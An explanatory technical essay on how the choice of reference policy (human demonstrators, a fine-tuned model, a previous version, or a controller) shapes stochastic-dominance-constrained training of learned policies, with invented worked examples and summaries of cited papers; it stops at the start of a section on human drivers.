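# Choosing the reference policy in a stochastic dominance constraint

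## Stochastic dominance and the part the reference plays

A stochastic dominance constraint requires an automated system's whole distribution of results to be at least as good as the distribution that another system or person produces. A developer can apply the constraint in training or before release. The other party's way of acting is the reference policy, or reference for short; the optimization literature calls it the benchmark. An ordinary performance target compares two averages, so a system can meet it while occasionally failing badly, if it does well enough the rest of the time. A dominance constraint prevents good results from offsetting bad ones in this way, because it compares the frequency of results at every level from the worst upward.

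Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, introduced optimization problems of this kind and illustrated them with a portfolio of investments. Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, extended the idea to systems that make a sequence of decisions, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, applied it to language models. In each setting, somebody has to choose the reference before the computation can start. For a learned policy, the four obvious candidates are the people who demonstrated the task, a language model so far trained only to imitate example responses (the fine-tuned model), the version already in service (the previous version), and a hand-built rule or control law (a controller).

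### Policies, rewards and outcome distributions

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. It can be a neural network, a page of written instructions or a driver's habits. A reward is a number that scores what follows, where higher is better, and a cost is a score where lower is better.

One policy earns different scores on different occasions, since both the policy and its surroundings involve chance. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, describe the standard case from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and numerical feedback. The policy takes an action in some starting state, collects a reward, lands in a new state and acts again. Adding up the rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, gives one number for the run:

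Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The outcome Z can differ from run to run. The outcome distribution is how often each value of Z comes up over many runs, and standard reinforcement learning optimizes only its average.

With a language model, a run may be a single prompt and response. Chittepu and colleagues draw a prompt from a pool, let the model respond, and score the response with a cost model trained on human judgements of harmfulness. The outcome distribution therefore depends on the pool as well as the model, so the same model will have a different distribution on a harder pool.

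Haskell and Jain instead look at the distribution of reward per time step over a very long run. The choice of unit can matter a great deal. Suppose two policies each spend one per cent of their time steps in a dangerous state, but the first passes through it briefly in every run and the second stays there for the whole of one run in a hundred. The danger is the same when measured per step but very different when measured per run. So a developer has to decide what counts as one outcome before comparing policies, and use the same unit for the reference.

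### Four references for one invented task

The figures below are invented for illustration. A developer scores each completed task as 0 (serious failure), 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Each entry is the probability of the corresponding score.

| Reference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .04 | .16 | .40 | .40 | 2.16 |
| Fine-tuned | .10 | .30 | .40 | .20 | 1.70 |
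| Previous | .03 | .12 | .35 | .50 | 2.32 |
| Controller | .01 | .09 | .85 | .05 | 1.94 |

The order by average score is Previous, Human, Controller, Fine-tuned. This ranking doesn't show what is odd about the Controller, which fails seriously in one task out of a hundred, a quarter as often as the people do, but almost never does better than adequate.

### First-order dominance

The cumulative probability at a level is the probability of an outcome at or below that level. An outcome X dominates an outcome Y in the first order if, for every level η,

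P(X ≤ η) ≤ P(Y ≤ η).

In words, for any result, X does that badly or worse no more often than Y does. Checking the four references takes only three columns, since every row reaches 1 at a score of 3.

| Reference | 0 | 1 or below | 2 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .04 | .20 | .60 |
| Fine-tuned | .10 | .40 | .80 |
| Previous | .03 | .15 | .50 |
| Controller | .01 | .10 | .95 |

Previous has a smaller entry than Human in all three columns, so Previous dominates Human. Human dominates Fine-tuned for the same reason, and therefore Previous dominates Fine-tuned too. Neither the Controller nor Human dominates the other. The Controller has smaller entries than Human at 0 and at 1 or below, but a much larger one at 2 or below (.95 against .60), because it so rarely produces a good result.

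An equivalent definition of the same relation shows why anyone would want so strict a test. A utility function u assigns a value to each outcome. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) restates Hadar and Russell's 1969 theorem that the cumulative condition holds exactly when the average of u(X) is at least the average of u(Y) for every non-decreasing u. A developer, a regulator and a customer may have different utility functions because they disagree about how much worse a serious failure is than a poor result. As long as none of them prefers a lower score to a higher one, all three will rate Previous at least as highly as Human. The plain score, u(x) = x, is one of these functions, so first-order dominance implies an average at least as high. The reverse does not hold, as Human and Controller show.

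Stochastic dominance compares the distributions of two policies' results, not their results on each case. Cen and colleagues note that X dominates Y in the first order exactly when one can construct two variables, distributed like X and Y, such that the first is never below the second. That construction may pair one policy's worst result with the other's worst, even if the two results come from different cases. In the table, Previous dominates Human, but the three tasks in a hundred on which Previous fails seriously could all be tasks that the people handle well. A developer who needs the new system to do no worse on every case needs a stronger condition than dominance.

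### Second-order dominance

First-order dominance gives as much protection to the top of the scale as to the bottom. Often a developer cares mainly about the bottom, and second-order dominance is the weaker relation that suits this. The shortfall of an outcome below a threshold η is the distance by which it misses η, or zero if it does not miss. X dominates Y in the second order if its average shortfall is no larger at any threshold:

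E[max(η − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(η − Y, 0)] for every η.

For Human at threshold 2, a score of 0 falls short by 2 and a score of 1 falls short by 1, so the average shortfall is .04 × 2 + .16 × 1 = .24. The other entries are calculated the same way. The shortfall is linear between whole-number thresholds, so these three columns are enough.

| Reference | Shortfall below 1 | Shortfall below 2 | Shortfall below 3 |
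|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .04 | .24 | .84 |
| Fine-tuned | .10 | .50 | 1.30 |
| Previous | .03 | .18 | .68 |
| Controller | .01 | .11 | 1.06 |

The Controller now beats Fine-tuned in every column. In the first order it did not, since it scores adequate or worse 95 per cent of the time against 80 per cent for Fine-tuned. Controller therefore dominates Fine-tuned in the second order only. (First-order dominance always brings second-order dominance with it, so Previous still dominates Human and Human still dominates Fine-tuned.)

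Dentcheva and Yi (2025), in *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport*, match second-order dominance to the utility functions that are non-decreasing and concave. A utility function is concave if each further step up the scale adds no more value than the step before it, which is the usual way to describe risk aversion. Everyone with such a utility function rates Controller at least as highly as Fine-tuned. Somebody who valued only good results would disagree, because Fine-tuned produces a good result 20 per cent of the time and Controller 5 per cent. That person's utility function is non-decreasing but not concave, so their preference counts in first-order dominance but not in second-order dominance.

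Dentcheva and Yi also give an equivalent form in terms of tails. X dominates Y in the second order when, for every fraction p, the average of X's worst p of outcomes is at least as high as the average of Y's. Over their worst tenth of tasks, Fine-tuned averages 0, Human 0.6 and Controller 0.9. At p = 1 the averages cover all outcomes, and the Controller's is lower than Human's.

### The constrained problem

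With these definitions the developer's problem takes one line:

maximize E[R(π)] over the available policies π, subject to Z(π) ⪰ Y.

Here R(π) is the reward that the developer wants more of, Z(π) is the outcome that the constraint covers, Y is a random outcome with the reference's distribution, and ⪰ is dominance in the order the developer has picked. R and Z may be the same quantity, but Haskell and Jain allow them to differ. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, maximize a helpfulness score, with a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model, and put the constraint on harm.

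Dai, Xue and colleagues (2022) state in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* that, in the portfolio case, no risk-averse investor will prefer the reference Y to a solution that satisfies second-order dominance. This guarantee compares the solution only with Y. Cen and colleagues object that the method ranks policies that dominate Y only by their average, so it treats two such policies with the same average as equally good even if one dominates the other.

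The usual way to solve the problem shows where Y enters the computation. Dai and colleagues write it as a contest over the quantity

E[R(π)] + E[u(Z(π))] − E[u(Y)],

where the solver picks π to make the quantity large and picks a utility function u to make it small. The function u plays the part of the multiplier, the weight that training puts on the constraint, and Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved that under second-order dominance the multipliers are concave non-decreasing utility functions. In effect the solver looks for the attitude to risk under which the current policy compares worst with the reference, and then adjusts the policy to suit that attitude. For any fixed u the last term is a constant. So the reference acts on the learned policy entirely through the choice of u: a reference with few serious failures leads to a u that punishes serious failures hard.

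When the outcome is a cost, the inequality reverses, and the learned policy's cumulative probability must be at least as high as the reference's at every level, because lower costs are better. If cost is 3 minus the score, Previous has cost 0 with probability .50 against .40 for Human, cost 1 or below with .85 against .80, and cost 2 or below with .97 against .96. The second-order comparison uses the average excess above each threshold instead of the average shortfall below it. The wording can be confusing because, in the notation of Chittepu and colleagues, the learned policy passes when the *reference's* costs dominate its own.

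Chittepu and colleagues' method also shows that a constraint in working code can be looser than the definition of dominance. It ranks each policy's costs from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, adds up the gaps where the learned policy's cost is lower, and requires the total to reach a set amount. With Human as the reference, the Controller's costs are lower by a total of 0.13 at some ranks, because it has fewer serious failures and poor results, and higher by a total of 0.35 at others, because it is merely adequate where the people are good. The test counts only the 0.13, so with a required total of 0.10 the Controller would pass without dominating. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not by itself certify dominance in the direction they want, and say only that the constraint encourages it.

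### Pairs that dominance cannot rank

Averages can rank any two policies, but dominance is a partial order and leaves some pairs unranked. The Controller and Human are unranked in both the first and second order. In the second order, this is because the Controller has the smaller shortfall below 1 and below 2, while Human has the smaller shortfall below 3. Two risk-averse people can reasonably disagree about which is better. One who values a good result no more than an adequate one gives the Controller an average of 1.89 and Human 1.76, while one who takes the scores at face value prefers Human by 2.16 to 1.94. This becomes a practical problem when a developer can't train any policy that is comparable with the reference.

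All of these formulas take Y as an input, so they can't be used to choose it. Xu and Liesiö (2026) describe the whole family of models as guaranteeing dominance over a "pre-specified benchmark distribution", provided some feasible solution dominates it. Specifying a benchmark is fairly easy in finance, and the portfolio model in Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2010), *Portfolio Optimization with Risk Control by Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, uses a market index or the return of a reference portfolio. Dentcheva and Yi observe that decision makers can often identify a benchmark that has an acceptable distribution and data for it. They add that other applications lack one, and that the choice is especially hard when decisions are made in sequence over many stages, as they are for many learned policies.

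A developer could use any of the four rows of the table as Y. The optimization is well defined with each, though the resulting policy may differ. Which row should the developer choose, and what would justify the choice?

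## How the reference changes which policy is chosen

Changing the reference usually changes which policy the developer chooses, because it changes which policies are admissible. A policy is admissible for a reference Y if its outcome dominates Y. From the set of admissible policies, A(Y), the developer chooses the one with the highest average reward.

### A stronger reference admits fewer policies

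Suppose that one reference, Y′, dominates another, Y. If a policy's outcome Z dominates Y′, then at every level η

P(Z ≤ η) ≤ P(Y′ ≤ η) ≤ P(Y ≤ η).

Suppose Y′ dominates Y. If Z dominates Y′, then at every threshold the cumulative probability of Z is at most that of Y′, which is at most that of Y. Z therefore dominates Y, so dominance is transitive, and every policy in A(Y′) is also in A(Y). The same argument works in the second order, with average shortfalls in place of cumulative probabilities.

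A stronger reference allows no policy that a weaker one rules out, so it never raises the average reward of the chosen policy and often lowers it. In exchange, the developer gets a more informative certificate. Previous dominates Human and Human dominates Fine-tuned, so a policy that passes against Previous needs no further test against the other two. A policy that passes against Fine-tuned fails seriously on at most one task in ten, which is the fine-tuned model's rate. People fail seriously much less often, so the policy may still not dominate Human or Previous. Every policy dominates a reference that scores 0 on every task, so passing against that reference gives the developer no information.

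First-order dominance doesn't rank the Controller against any of the other three, so we can't use transitivity to work out how using it as the reference changes which policy is chosen, and have to solve the problem instead.

### Two policies and their mixtures

Suppose that training has produced two policies, one cautious and one bold.

| Policy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
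| Cautious | .01 | .09 | .45 | .45 | 2.34 |
| Bold | .06 | .04 | .20 | .70 | 2.54 |

The developer can deploy the cautious policy, the bold policy, or a mix that sends each task to the bold policy with probability t, the bold share, and to the cautious policy otherwise. The mix scores 0 with probability .01 + .05t, 1 or below with probability .10, and 2 or below with probability .55 − .25t. Its average score is 2.34 + .20t. As the bold share rises, good results and serious failures both become more common, but the probability of a poor result or worse stays at .10.

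A comparison of averages would be useless here. Even the cautious policy's 2.34 is above the highest reference average, 2.32 for Previous, so the developer would deploy the bold policy whichever reference they had picked. First-order dominance separates the cases. With Human as the reference, the mix passes if

- .01 + .05t ≤ .04, which means t ≤ .6;
- .10 ≤ .20, which always holds;
- .55 − .25t ≤ .60, which always holds.

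The average rises with t, so the developer chooses the largest t that the constraint allows, which is .6. The same reasoning applies to the other references.

| Reference | Bold shares admitted | Share chosen | Average score | Serious failures, chosen policy | Serious failures, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2.54 | .06 | .10 |
| Human | 0 to .6 | .6 | 2.46 | .04 | .04 |
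| Previous | .2 to .4 | .4 | 2.42 | .03 | .03 |
| Controller | 0 only | 0 | 2.34 | .01 | .01 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the average score changes by less than a tenth, but the rate of serious failure changes sixfold. Someone who looked only at average scores would conclude that the choice of reference hardly matters.

With Fine-tuned as the reference, the constraint is slack, and the developer would deploy the bold policy even without it. In the other three rows, the chosen policy fails seriously exactly as often as the reference does. I think this is the least intuitive feature of the method. A developer might pick Human because the system should be at least as safe as people are, and would then get a system that fails seriously as often as people do, although a policy with a quarter of that rate was available. This happens because the optimizer allows as many serious failures as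 the constraint permits when doing so raises the average.

The admitted ranges for Previous, Human and Fine-tuned are nested, as the proof requires. Previous also sets a lower limit, which the others don't, because the cautious policy alone doesn't dominate it in the first order. The cautious policy fails seriously a third as often as Previous, but it scores adequate or worse in 55 per cent of tasks, against 50 per cent for Previous. Under second-order dominance the lower limit disappears. The mix's average shortfalls below 1, 2 and 3 are .01 + .05t, .11 + .05t and .66 − .20t, against .03, .18 and .68 for Previous, so every share from 0 to .4 passes. The developer still chooses .4. The two orders lead to the same policy for all four references, since the upper limit on t always comes from serious failures and both orders limit those in the same way.

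When the Controller is the reference, only the cautious policy is admissible. That policy is also admissible against Human, but the Controller doesn't dominate Human, so this depends on which policies are available. If the developer could also deploy the Controller itself, it would pass against itself and fail against Human. The cautious policy fails against Previous, because it gives a good result in only 45 per cent of tasks and people who rely on the previous version are used to 50.

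Dai and colleagues point out that one problem can include several dominance constraints, each with its own reference. The admissible policies are those that satisfy every constraint. Adding Human as a reference alongside Previous changes nothing, because Previous dominates Human and dominance is transitive. Adding the Controller alongside Previous leaves no admissible mix under first-order dominance and only the cautious policy under second-order dominance.

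### The attitude to risk that comes with a reference

A second-order constraint is a list of requirements, one for each threshold η. Attach a weight λ(η) ≥ 0 to each, and subtract from the reward the weighted amount by which the policy breaks it:

L = E[R(π)] − Σ λ(η) { E[max(η − Z, 0)] − E[max(η − Y, 0)] }.

This is the Lagrangian, the standard device for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Now collect the weights into a single function,

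u(x) = − Σ λ(η) max(η − x, 0),

and L turns into E[R(π)] + E[u(Z)] − E[u(Y)], the quantity that the solver and its opponent contest. Each term −max(η − x, 0) climbs with slope 1 until x reaches η and is flat from there on, so u, a sum of such terms with non-negative weights, is non-decreasing and concave, in line with the general result of Dentcheva and Ruszczyński. The developer never wrote this utility function down. It came out of the reference and the set of policies on offer.

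In the example, only the requirement at threshold 1 limits the developer, and the shortfall there equals the probability of a serious failure. Raising the bold share by .2 adds .04 to the average score and .01 to the rate of serious failure. These effects cancel when serious failure has a weight of .04/.01 = 4, so u(0) = −4 and u is zero at scores of 1, 2 and 3. Adding u to the ordinary score gives −4, 1, 2 and 3. On this scale the cautious policy averages 2.34 − .04 = 2.30 and the bold one 2.54 − .24 = 2.30, so a person with this utility function is indifferent between them.

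Each reference thus brings an attitude to serious failure with it:

- Fine-tuned gives a weight of 0, so the developer behaves as if a serious failure cost only the points lost.
- Human and Previous both give a weight of 4.
- The Controller gives 4 or any larger number, since any of these keeps the bold share at 0.

Human and Previous imply the same attitude but lead to different policies. With a weight of 4, every mix is worth 2.30, so the weight alone doesn't determine the bold share. The share is determined by a further condition, that the chosen policy and the reference have the same average utility, E[u(Z)] = E[u(Y)]. This average is −.16 for Human and −.12 for Previous, which means failure rates of .04 and .03. With more than two policies to mix, the weight would usually rise as the reference got stricter, because the developer would first use the ways of avoiding failures that sacrifice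 the least.

Haskell and Jain motivate dominance constraints partly by the difficulty of choosing one utility function to represent a decision maker without a lot of information. Pointing to a reference is easier, but the weight it puts on serious failures, here 4, might be wrong, and the developer learns it only after solving the problem. Suppose the developer thinks a serious failure is 10 points worse than its score suggests, rather than 4. Then the mix chosen with Human as the reference is worth 2.46 − .40 = 2.06, and the cautious policy is worth 2.34 − .10 = 2.24. The guarantee still holds, since Human is worth only 1.76, but the developer would have preferred the cautious policy. It seems worth reading off the weight after training and asking whether anyone would defend it.

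First-order constraints work similarly, but with a wider class of functions. The weight at level η now multiplies the probability of an outcome at or below η, so u is made of steps and is non-decreasing but need not be concave. In each round, Dai and colleagues' solver samples outcomes from the current policy and the reference, finds the levels at which the policy has more outcomes at or below them than the reference does, and puts steps there. Since a step has no slope for training to follow, the solver substitutes a smooth S-shaped curve. It also caps the total weight at 1, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge loosens the problem. Taken literally, that cap would be too low in the example, where the weight has to be 4, and the solver would move to the bold policy. The developer could avoid this by dividing the reward by more than four.

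First-order constraints can also make the problem nonconvex, meaning that a blend of two admissible solutions may be inadmissible. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's *Semi-Infinite Probabilistic Optimization* (2004) treats this as the main difficulty. Suppose one investment pays 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and another pays 1 if it lands tails and 0 otherwise. Each matches a reference that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half of each pays .5 for certain, which passes the second-order test but fails the first-order test at .5, where its cumulative probability is 1 and the reference's is .5. Choosing between two policies at random avoids the problem, because the mix's cumulative probabilities are weighted averages of the two policies' own, so if both pass, every mix passes. Averaging the two policies' actions on each task does not guarantee that the result passes.

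### Decisions made in sequence

The standard model for policies that act repeatedly is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Haskell and Jain show that constraining the distribution of reward per time step in this model gives a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

They do it by choosing how often things happen instead of choosing a policy directly. Let x(s,a) be the long-run fraction of time steps in which the system is in state s and takes action a. With finitely many states and actions the problem is to

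maximize Σ r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to three kinds of condition. The fractions are non-negative and add up to 1. The system enters each state as often as it leaves it. And for each threshold η

Σ x(s,a) max(η − z(s,a), 0) ≤ E[max(η − Y, 0)],

where r and z are the per-step versions of R and Z. All of these are linear in x. The policy follows by division: in state s, take action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the total time spent in s. Haskell and Jain show that, under some technical assumptions, the developer loses nothing by considering only policies of this kind, which look at the current state and may choose at random. The example has the same feature, since the best policy for Human is a random mix.

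The only thresholds needed are the outcome levels that the reference can produce. If the reference has four possible scores, there are four inequalities, and the implied utility function can bend only at those scores. So the reference determines where the attitude to risk may change, and the rewards and available actions determine how sharply it changes.

The multiplier then appears in the equation that describes the best action in each state:

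g + h(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + u(z(s,a)) + Σ P(j | s,a) h(j) }.

Here P(j | s,a) is the probability of moving to state j, g is the long-run average payoff per step, and h(s) measures how good it is to be in state s. This is the ordinary equation for maximizing average reward, with r + u(z) as the reward. A developer who knew u in advance could drop the constraint and add u to the reward. But several policies may then tie, as in the example, and the developer couldn't tell from the reward alone which of them meets the constraint.

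Haskell and Jain prove theorems and formulate a portfolio problem, but they report no numerical results, and they say that in practice the transition probabilities are unknown and have to be learned. Their discounted version adds up the shortfalls of individual steps rather than measuring the shortfall of a run's total reward. A developer who cares about whole runs would need to set the problem up differently, for example by including the reward so far in the state.

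### The price of a small change in the reference

The implied utility function also shows how much the best average reward falls when the reference is made slightly stricter. Dentcheva and Römisch (2013), in *Stability and Sensitivity of Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization Models*, call this function the shadow utility and prove how the best attainable value responds to small shifts in the problem's distributions. Their result covers full distributions, for second-order dominance and higher orders. If only the reference changes slightly, the best average reward falls by the increase in the reference's average shadow utility. The Lagrangian suggests this, since the reference Y appears only in its last term, −E[u(Y)].

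In the example the best average score is

2.30 − E[u(Y)] = 2.30 + 4 × (the reference's rate of serious failure).

Each .01 increase in the permitted frequency of serious failures raises the average score by .04. The formula gives 2.46 for Human, 2.42 for Previous and 2.34 for the Controller, as in the table. Human and Previous differ at every score, but only the difference at 0 affects the formula's result. If the people turned a few more adequate results into good ones, the chosen policy would stay the same. The shadow utility can help a developer decide which parts of the reference to work on, since a small error in the frequency of serious failures changes the answer and a small error in the frequency of good results does not.

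The multiplier stays the same only over a range of budgets. With Fine-tuned as the reference, the failure rate is .10 and the formula gives 2.70, but no mix can average more than 2.54. Raising the budget past .06, the bold policy's own failure rate, has no benefit, so the multiplier is zero beyond that point. The same thing happens with a fixed reference if better policies become available.

Dentcheva and Römisch's theorems also have conditions that a developer should check, including that the problem is convex. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the weight found during training is an estimate that no theorem supports. The mixes in the example are simple enough to check by hand. Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński study the same questions for first-order dominance in *Stability and Sensitivity of Optimization Problems with First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*. Dentcheva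 and Römisch say the two formulas for the change in value are very similar.

They also assume that some available policy beats the reference strictly, with a smaller average shortfall at every threshold in the range that the constraint covers. The cautious policy does this against Fine-tuned, Human and Previous. No mix does it against the Controller, because the lowest failure rate of any mix only equals the Controller's .01. Haskell and Jain note that their finite linear program doesn't need this condition for the multipliers to exist, and in the example they do exist. But without it, the choice of policy becomes sensitive to small errors in measuring the reference. If the developer measures the Controller's failure rate as .02 instead of .01, with correspondingly fewer poor results, the admitted shares run up to .2 and the best average rises to 2.38. If the developer measures it as .009,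 no mix passes.

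## Human demonstrators as the reference

The main argument for choosing human demonstrators as the reference is that people already do most of the work developers want to automate, and customers, employers and regulators already live with the results. If a system first-order dominates the demonstrators, all of these groups have a reason to accept the change, whatever their attitudes to risk. The developer also doesn't have to decide from scratch how many failures are tolerable, because the current human failure rate can serve as the standard.

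The argument has a gap, since people may tolerate a failure rate in each other but refuse it in a machine, or object to the machine for other reasons. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that officials in some of the largest American cities remain reluctant to admit Waymo's driverless taxis despite their favourable crash figures. The officials cite disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs, which a comparison of crashes does not measure.

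A developer who accepts the argument still has to say which people, working under what conditions.

### Novices, experts and the pool

Suppose that half of the demonstrations behind the invented Human row come from experts and half from novices.

| People | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | .02 | .10 | .40 | .48 | 2.34 |
| Novices | .06 | .22 | .40 | .32 | 1.98 |
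| Human (the pool) | .04 | .16 | .40 | .40 | 2.16 |

Experts first-order dominate the pool, and the pool first-order dominates novices. The developer again chooses among mixes of the cautious policy, which fails seriously in 1% of tasks, and the bold policy, which fails seriously in 6%.

| Reference | Bold share chosen | Average score | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | .2 | 2.38 | .02 |
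| Human (the pool) | .6 | 2.46 | .04 |
| Novices | 1 | 2.54 | .06 |

The novices' failures make serious failure more common in the pool, and the constraint lets the policy fail as often as the pool does. If a fraction e of the demonstrations come from experts, the developer deploys a bold share of 1 − .8e. Moving ten per cent of the demonstrations from experts to novices therefore adds .004 to the rate of serious failure in the deployed system. A developer in a hurry has reason to hire novices both because they loosen the constraint and because they are cheaper to recruit.

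The mixture also determines what a developer can claim about the version already in service. Previous dominates the pool but not the experts, because it fails seriously in three tasks out of a hundred and the experts do so in only two.

The developer should not always exclude novices. If novices would do a third of the work were the system not deployed, a pool that is one-third novices represents what the system replaces, and an experts-only reference could rule out a system that would have improved outcomes. It makes sense to weight each person by their share of the real work, which may be very different from their share of the recorded demonstrations. A narrower pool also leaves fewer results for estimating the tail.

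"Best human" can mean the best person, or the best result that anyone achieved on each task. Suppose three people from the pool attempt every task independently and the developer keeps the best attempt. The chance that all three fail seriously is .04³, or about one in sixteen thousand, and no mix of the two policies comes close to that. Nobody works to this standard either, unless a team produces three versions of everything and can tell which is best. In practice the chance would be higher, because people tend to fail on the same hard tasks and so the three attempts would not be independent.

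Time and tools change the distribution, just as skill does. A person with ten minutes and no software will produce a different distribution from the same person with a day and a colleague to check the result. If the aim is to compare the system with what would happen without it, the demonstrators should have the time and tools they would have on the job, even if the system finishes in seconds. With a single demonstrator, the constraint also reflects that person's weaknesses, so if a careful worker is bad at one kind of task, the constraint allows the system to be bad at it too.

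### Beating demonstrations one at a time

Imitation learning trains a policy from recorded demonstrations, and a policy that imitates the whole pool tends to pick up the pool's failures along with its skill. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* that older methods match or exceed the average demonstration, which is a low standard if many demonstrations are poor. They try to beat every demonstration separately.

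The method first describes each demonstration by its cost features, which are quantities where less is better. For a person moving a cursor to a target, the features are sums over time of squared distance from the target, squared velocity and squared acceleration, along the direct path and across it. The method assumes that the demonstrator's real cost is a weighted sum of these features with no negative weights. The weights can be unknown and can differ from one demonstration to the next. A policy's behaviour Pareto dominates a demonstration if it has no more of any feature, and its cost is then no higher than the demonstration's, whatever the weights.

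No single behaviour may achieve this against every demonstration, so the method minimizes how far the policy falls short of it. For feature k, with ξ the policy's behaviour and ξ̃ the demonstration, the subdominance is

max( αₖ ( fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃) ) + 1, 0 ).

Here fₖ is the amount of the feature and αₖ is a slope that training adjusts. The expression is a hinge that is zero when the policy beats the demonstration by at least the margin 1/αₖ, and rises linearly as the policy falls further short of that margin. Training sums the hinges over the features, or takes the largest, and averages the result over the demonstrations.

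The score from the running example can serve as a single feature if cost is 3 minus the score. With a slope of 2, the margin is half a point. Suppose the policy produces an adequate result, with cost 1:

- against a serious failure (cost 3), the hinge is max(2 × (1 − 3) + 1, 0) = 0;
- against a poor result (cost 2), it is max(2 × (1 − 2) + 1, 0) = 0;
- against an adequate result (cost 1), it is 1;
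- against a good result (cost 0), it is 3.

The two weakest kinds of demonstration no longer affect training, because their hinge loss stays at zero if the policy gets slightly better or worse. The adequate demonstration still affects it, because the policy only equals that demonstration and hasn't beaten it by the margin. Novices' failures therefore have the opposite effect here from their effect in a dominance constraint, where each one loosens the limit on the learned policy.

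Ziebart and colleagues' training algorithm repeats four steps. It computes the best behaviour under the current cost weights and finds the demonstrations that this behaviour doesn't beat by the margin. It then raises the slope for each feature where the behaviour beats those demonstrations and lowers it where the behaviour loses to them. Finally, it puts more weight on the features in which the hinge is still positive. The number of active demonstrations also gives a guarantee. If 30 of 200 remain active at the end, the policy should on average beat at least 85 per cent of new demonstrations from the same population.

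In the test, 20 people each moved a cursor to 300 circular targets, with 200 tasks used for training and 100 for testing. The behaviour learned through subdominance training beat 78 per cent of the test demonstrations on every feature. Ziebart and colleagues compared it with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function by treating demonstrations as noisy attempts to minimize it. That method beat 50 per cent, and 72 per cent after they removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data. Removing slow demonstrations made subdominance training gradually worse, since some of them resembled the test demonstrations, and the older method did better once 70 per cent were gone. A developer who uses subdominance probably shouldn't filter the demonstrations much before training.

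### What subdominance certifies

This is dominance over single demonstrations in cost features, not over a distribution of outcomes, and the running example shows that the two can disagree. If the policy's result on a task is unrelated to the demonstrator's and the slope stays at 2, subdominance averaged over the policy's results and the Human demonstrations is 1.26 for the cautious policy and 1.05 for the bold one. Training would therefore move all the way to the bold policy, which dominates Human in neither order. The bold policy's many good results outweigh its failures, as they do in an ordinary average.

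Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, extend the method to neural network policies. They drop the cost weights and use the subdominance itself as the signal for reinforcement learning. They assume that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough for their own purposes, which others can't see. If the demonstrator's standard depends on the cost features in the assumed way, zero subdominance against a demonstration guarantees that the demonstrator would accept the policy's behaviour.

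They ran the method on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a robot walk, using 100 demonstrations per task from a deliberately mediocre trained policy. The last column shows how often the learned policy beat a demonstration on every feature, divided by how often one random demonstration beat another.

| Task | Demonstrations, average return | Learned policy, average return | Relative rate of beating demonstrations |
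|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 198 | 2.64 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 268 | 1.03 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,470 | 1.63 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,591 | 1.93 |
| Walker | 891 | 1,688 | 1.44 |

The figures are for the version that learns by running the policy in the simulator. Its average return exceeded the demonstrators' in every environment. On Lunar Lander its average return was more than twice theirs, but it beat individual demonstrations hardly more often than they beat each other.

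Human demonstrations were much harder to surpass. Non-expert players landed the spacecraft with a game controller and scored between −419 and 303, with an average of 173. The same version of the method averaged 193, the other four versions between −487 and 6, and the five older methods between −569 and −75. So the paper's only result that surpasses real people was achieved by one version out of five, and only on average.

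Shah and colleagues give a standard deviation of 5 for the learned policy's scores and 118 for the human players'. A policy that scored exactly 193 every time would second-order dominate any reference with an average of 193 or less, because its average shortfall below any threshold could not exceed the reference's. It would not first-order dominate the players, since at least one of them reached 303. If the learned policy's landings really vary so little, a risk-averse judge would very likely prefer it to the players.

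The cost features also need checking. One version of the method learned its own features from demonstrations roughly sorted into acceptable and unacceptable. On Lunar Lander with the synthetic demonstrations, its policy beat the demonstrations on the original features 2.24 times as often as they beat each other, the highest rate of any method on that task, but its average return was −269.

Subdominance at least needs no score for the people's work. A dominance constraint does, and often nobody has one. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from demonstrations, and Wu and colleagues do this with whole distributions. They look for a reward, itself random, under which the expert's total outcome dominates the learner's in the first order, and they measure any violation by the area where the expert's cumulative probability lies above the learner's:

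∫ max( F_expert(z) − F_learner(z), 0 ) dz.

The constraint here applies to the reward, not the policy, and requires the expert's outcomes to stochastically dominate the learner's. The learner tries to raise the average of its worst five per cent of outcomes under that reward.

In Wu and colleagues' robot tasks, the experts were trained agents that avoided risk, not people. Given ten demonstrations, and with rare random penalties for unsafe movement, the method averaged 3,469 on HalfCheetah and 886 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,540 and 892. Simply copying the expert's actions reached 2,828 and 346. In another HalfCheetah test, replacing the dominance measure with a comparison of averages lowered performance from 1 to 0.22, on a scale where the worst variant scores 0 and the best scores 1.

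A developer could score both the demonstrators and the policy with a reward learned in this way, but the test would be biased towards the demonstrators, because the method selects a reward under which the expert scores higher than other policies. A policy that failed the test might be worse than the demonstrators or merely different from them.

### Three versions of the human driver

Driving has better records of human failure than most work, and developers there have had to choose among several human references.

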